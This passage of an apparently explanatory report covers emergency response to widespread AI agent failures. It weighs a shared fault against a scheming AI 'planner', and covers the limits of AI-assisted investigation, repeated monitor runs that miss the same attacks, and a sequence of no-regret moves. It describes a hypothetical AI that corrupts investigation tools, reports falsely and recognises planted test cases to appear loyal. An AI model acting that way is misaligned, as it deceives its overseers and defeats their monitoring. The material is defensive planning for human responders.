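If they are broadly right, vendors that rely on the same cheap techniques could produce models that are misaligned for the same reason. Joint defection would then be more likely, and another vendor's AI would be a less reliable replacement for a suspected planner. The very different cheating rates that Gray Swan found are a reason for caution about this argument, since similar methods can evidently produce quite different behavior.

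### Using AI to investigate AI

If investigators use AI to read the logs, as they did after the Hugging Face attack, that AI might rely on the same false data as the systems it examines, or be another instance of the planner.

Investigators can use such a tool more safely to find leads than to rule things out. If it flags a suspicious payment, a person can check the bank's record, whatever the tool's motives. But if it reports finding nothing, investigators would have to repeat the search to check. A real lead could still be a distraction, so people should also select some records themselves and examine them without the tool.

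Suppose investigators start with a 20% probability that there is a planner. A trustworthy tool would miss a planner 10% of the time, and would report nothing suspicious 95% of the time if there is only a shared fault. A clean report then lowers the probability of a planner to about 3%. But if there is a 30% chance that any planner also controls the tool and would make it report nothing, the same report lowers the probability only to about 9%.

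Running the same monitor again may not help much. Axios reports that Anthropic ran an automated monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time and missed 20 every time. It caught the other 12 at least once each, so its average catch rate was at least 23%. If the runs had been independent, with a 23% chance of catching each attack, all ten would have missed only about 7% of the attacks instead of half.

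A tool from an unaffected vendor is a better choice, though different vendors' models often make the same mistakes. Investigators could also use an older model stored offline before the emergency, and simple programs for jobs such as matching times or counting payments. Before trusting any tool, they should hide known cases in the logs and see how many it finds. The tool should be able to read copies of the logs but not change them, contact other systems or carry out the response. An AI planning treachery might still recognise the planted cases, so a good score is better evidence that the tool is free of shared faults than that it is loyal.

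### First moves that work under either cause

In RAND's exercises, players looked for "no-regret" moves that would make sense whoever had attacked. Smith and colleagues report that these included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But if the cause is a shared fault, isolating a data centre could stop healthy agents that are still delivering medicine to hospitals. Responders should therefore protect essential services before isolating anything large.

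A reasonable order is as follows, though different teams could start several of these steps together:

| Move | If the fault is shared | If there is a planner | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Talk over a separate channel | Companies can compare faults | The planner finds it harder to read or fake messages | Separate phones or radios, printed contacts, a way to confirm who is speaking |
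| 2. Put the most urgent services under human control | Fuel, power and medicine keep moving | The planner loses influence over them | Trained staff, written procedures, simple software, spare stocks |
| 3. Block agents' irreversible actions, such as large payments and new access | Errors do less damage | The planner gains less | Limits that customers can set without the vendor's console |
| 4. Copy logs and memory | Investigators can find the trigger | The planner cannot erase the copies | Storage that no agent can alter |
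| 5. Cut connections between affected agents and others | The cascade slows | The planner loses contact with hijacked systems | A map of connections and switches that staff have tested |
| 6. Remove the suspected trigger and tell others how | The fault may end | Little is lost | Earlier software, clean data, a closed test environment |
| 7. Isolate a vendor if a planner is likely enough | Responders avoid it unless the risk justifies it | The planner loses its main base | Agreed costs, legal authority, someone on duty to decide |
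| 8. Restore service in stages, with few permissions | A remaining fault affects few people | A surviving planner regains little | Rules for when to restore, and people to watch |

In the hypothetical hour, the haulage firms could first phone drivers and send them back to their scheduled depots. Grid staff could take over scheduling power stations, and the banks could approve urgent fuel payments by hand. None of these steps would require access to the vendor's locked console or a theory about who locked it. If the banks then found the bad sanctions list, they could remove it and restart a few agents on small payments. The other agents would stay restricted until investigators had also explained the lockout.

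The fifth move needs care because agents may depend on their connections to do ordinary work. Staff should first disconnect the agents whose jobs people have already taken over. Where the equipment allows it, they should cut the ability to send instructions before cutting incoming safety data, such as readings from power lines.

The players in RAND's exercises would have found several of these moves difficult. They doubted that the US government could shut down chosen machines without shutting down everything. They wanted manual backups, trusted communications, a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack, and a private channel to China for dealing with a rogue AI. In two of the exercises they asked for plans for speaking to the public, but they disagreed about what to ask people to do. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians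 would destroy machines everyone needed. Until the cause is known, telling people which services to use and which machines to leave alone is safer than asking them to destroy any.

Manual backups are the hardest preparation to keep up, because staff lose practice as AI does more of the work. A hospital pharmacy might manage without its AI for an hour but not for three days. Companies therefore need to measure how long each backup lasts, which they can do in drills that actually remove the AI. Organisers could also give every team the same first hour of a scenario, then tell half of them that the failure was an accident and the other half that it was planned. Every team should still have power, fuel and medicine moving when they learn the cause.
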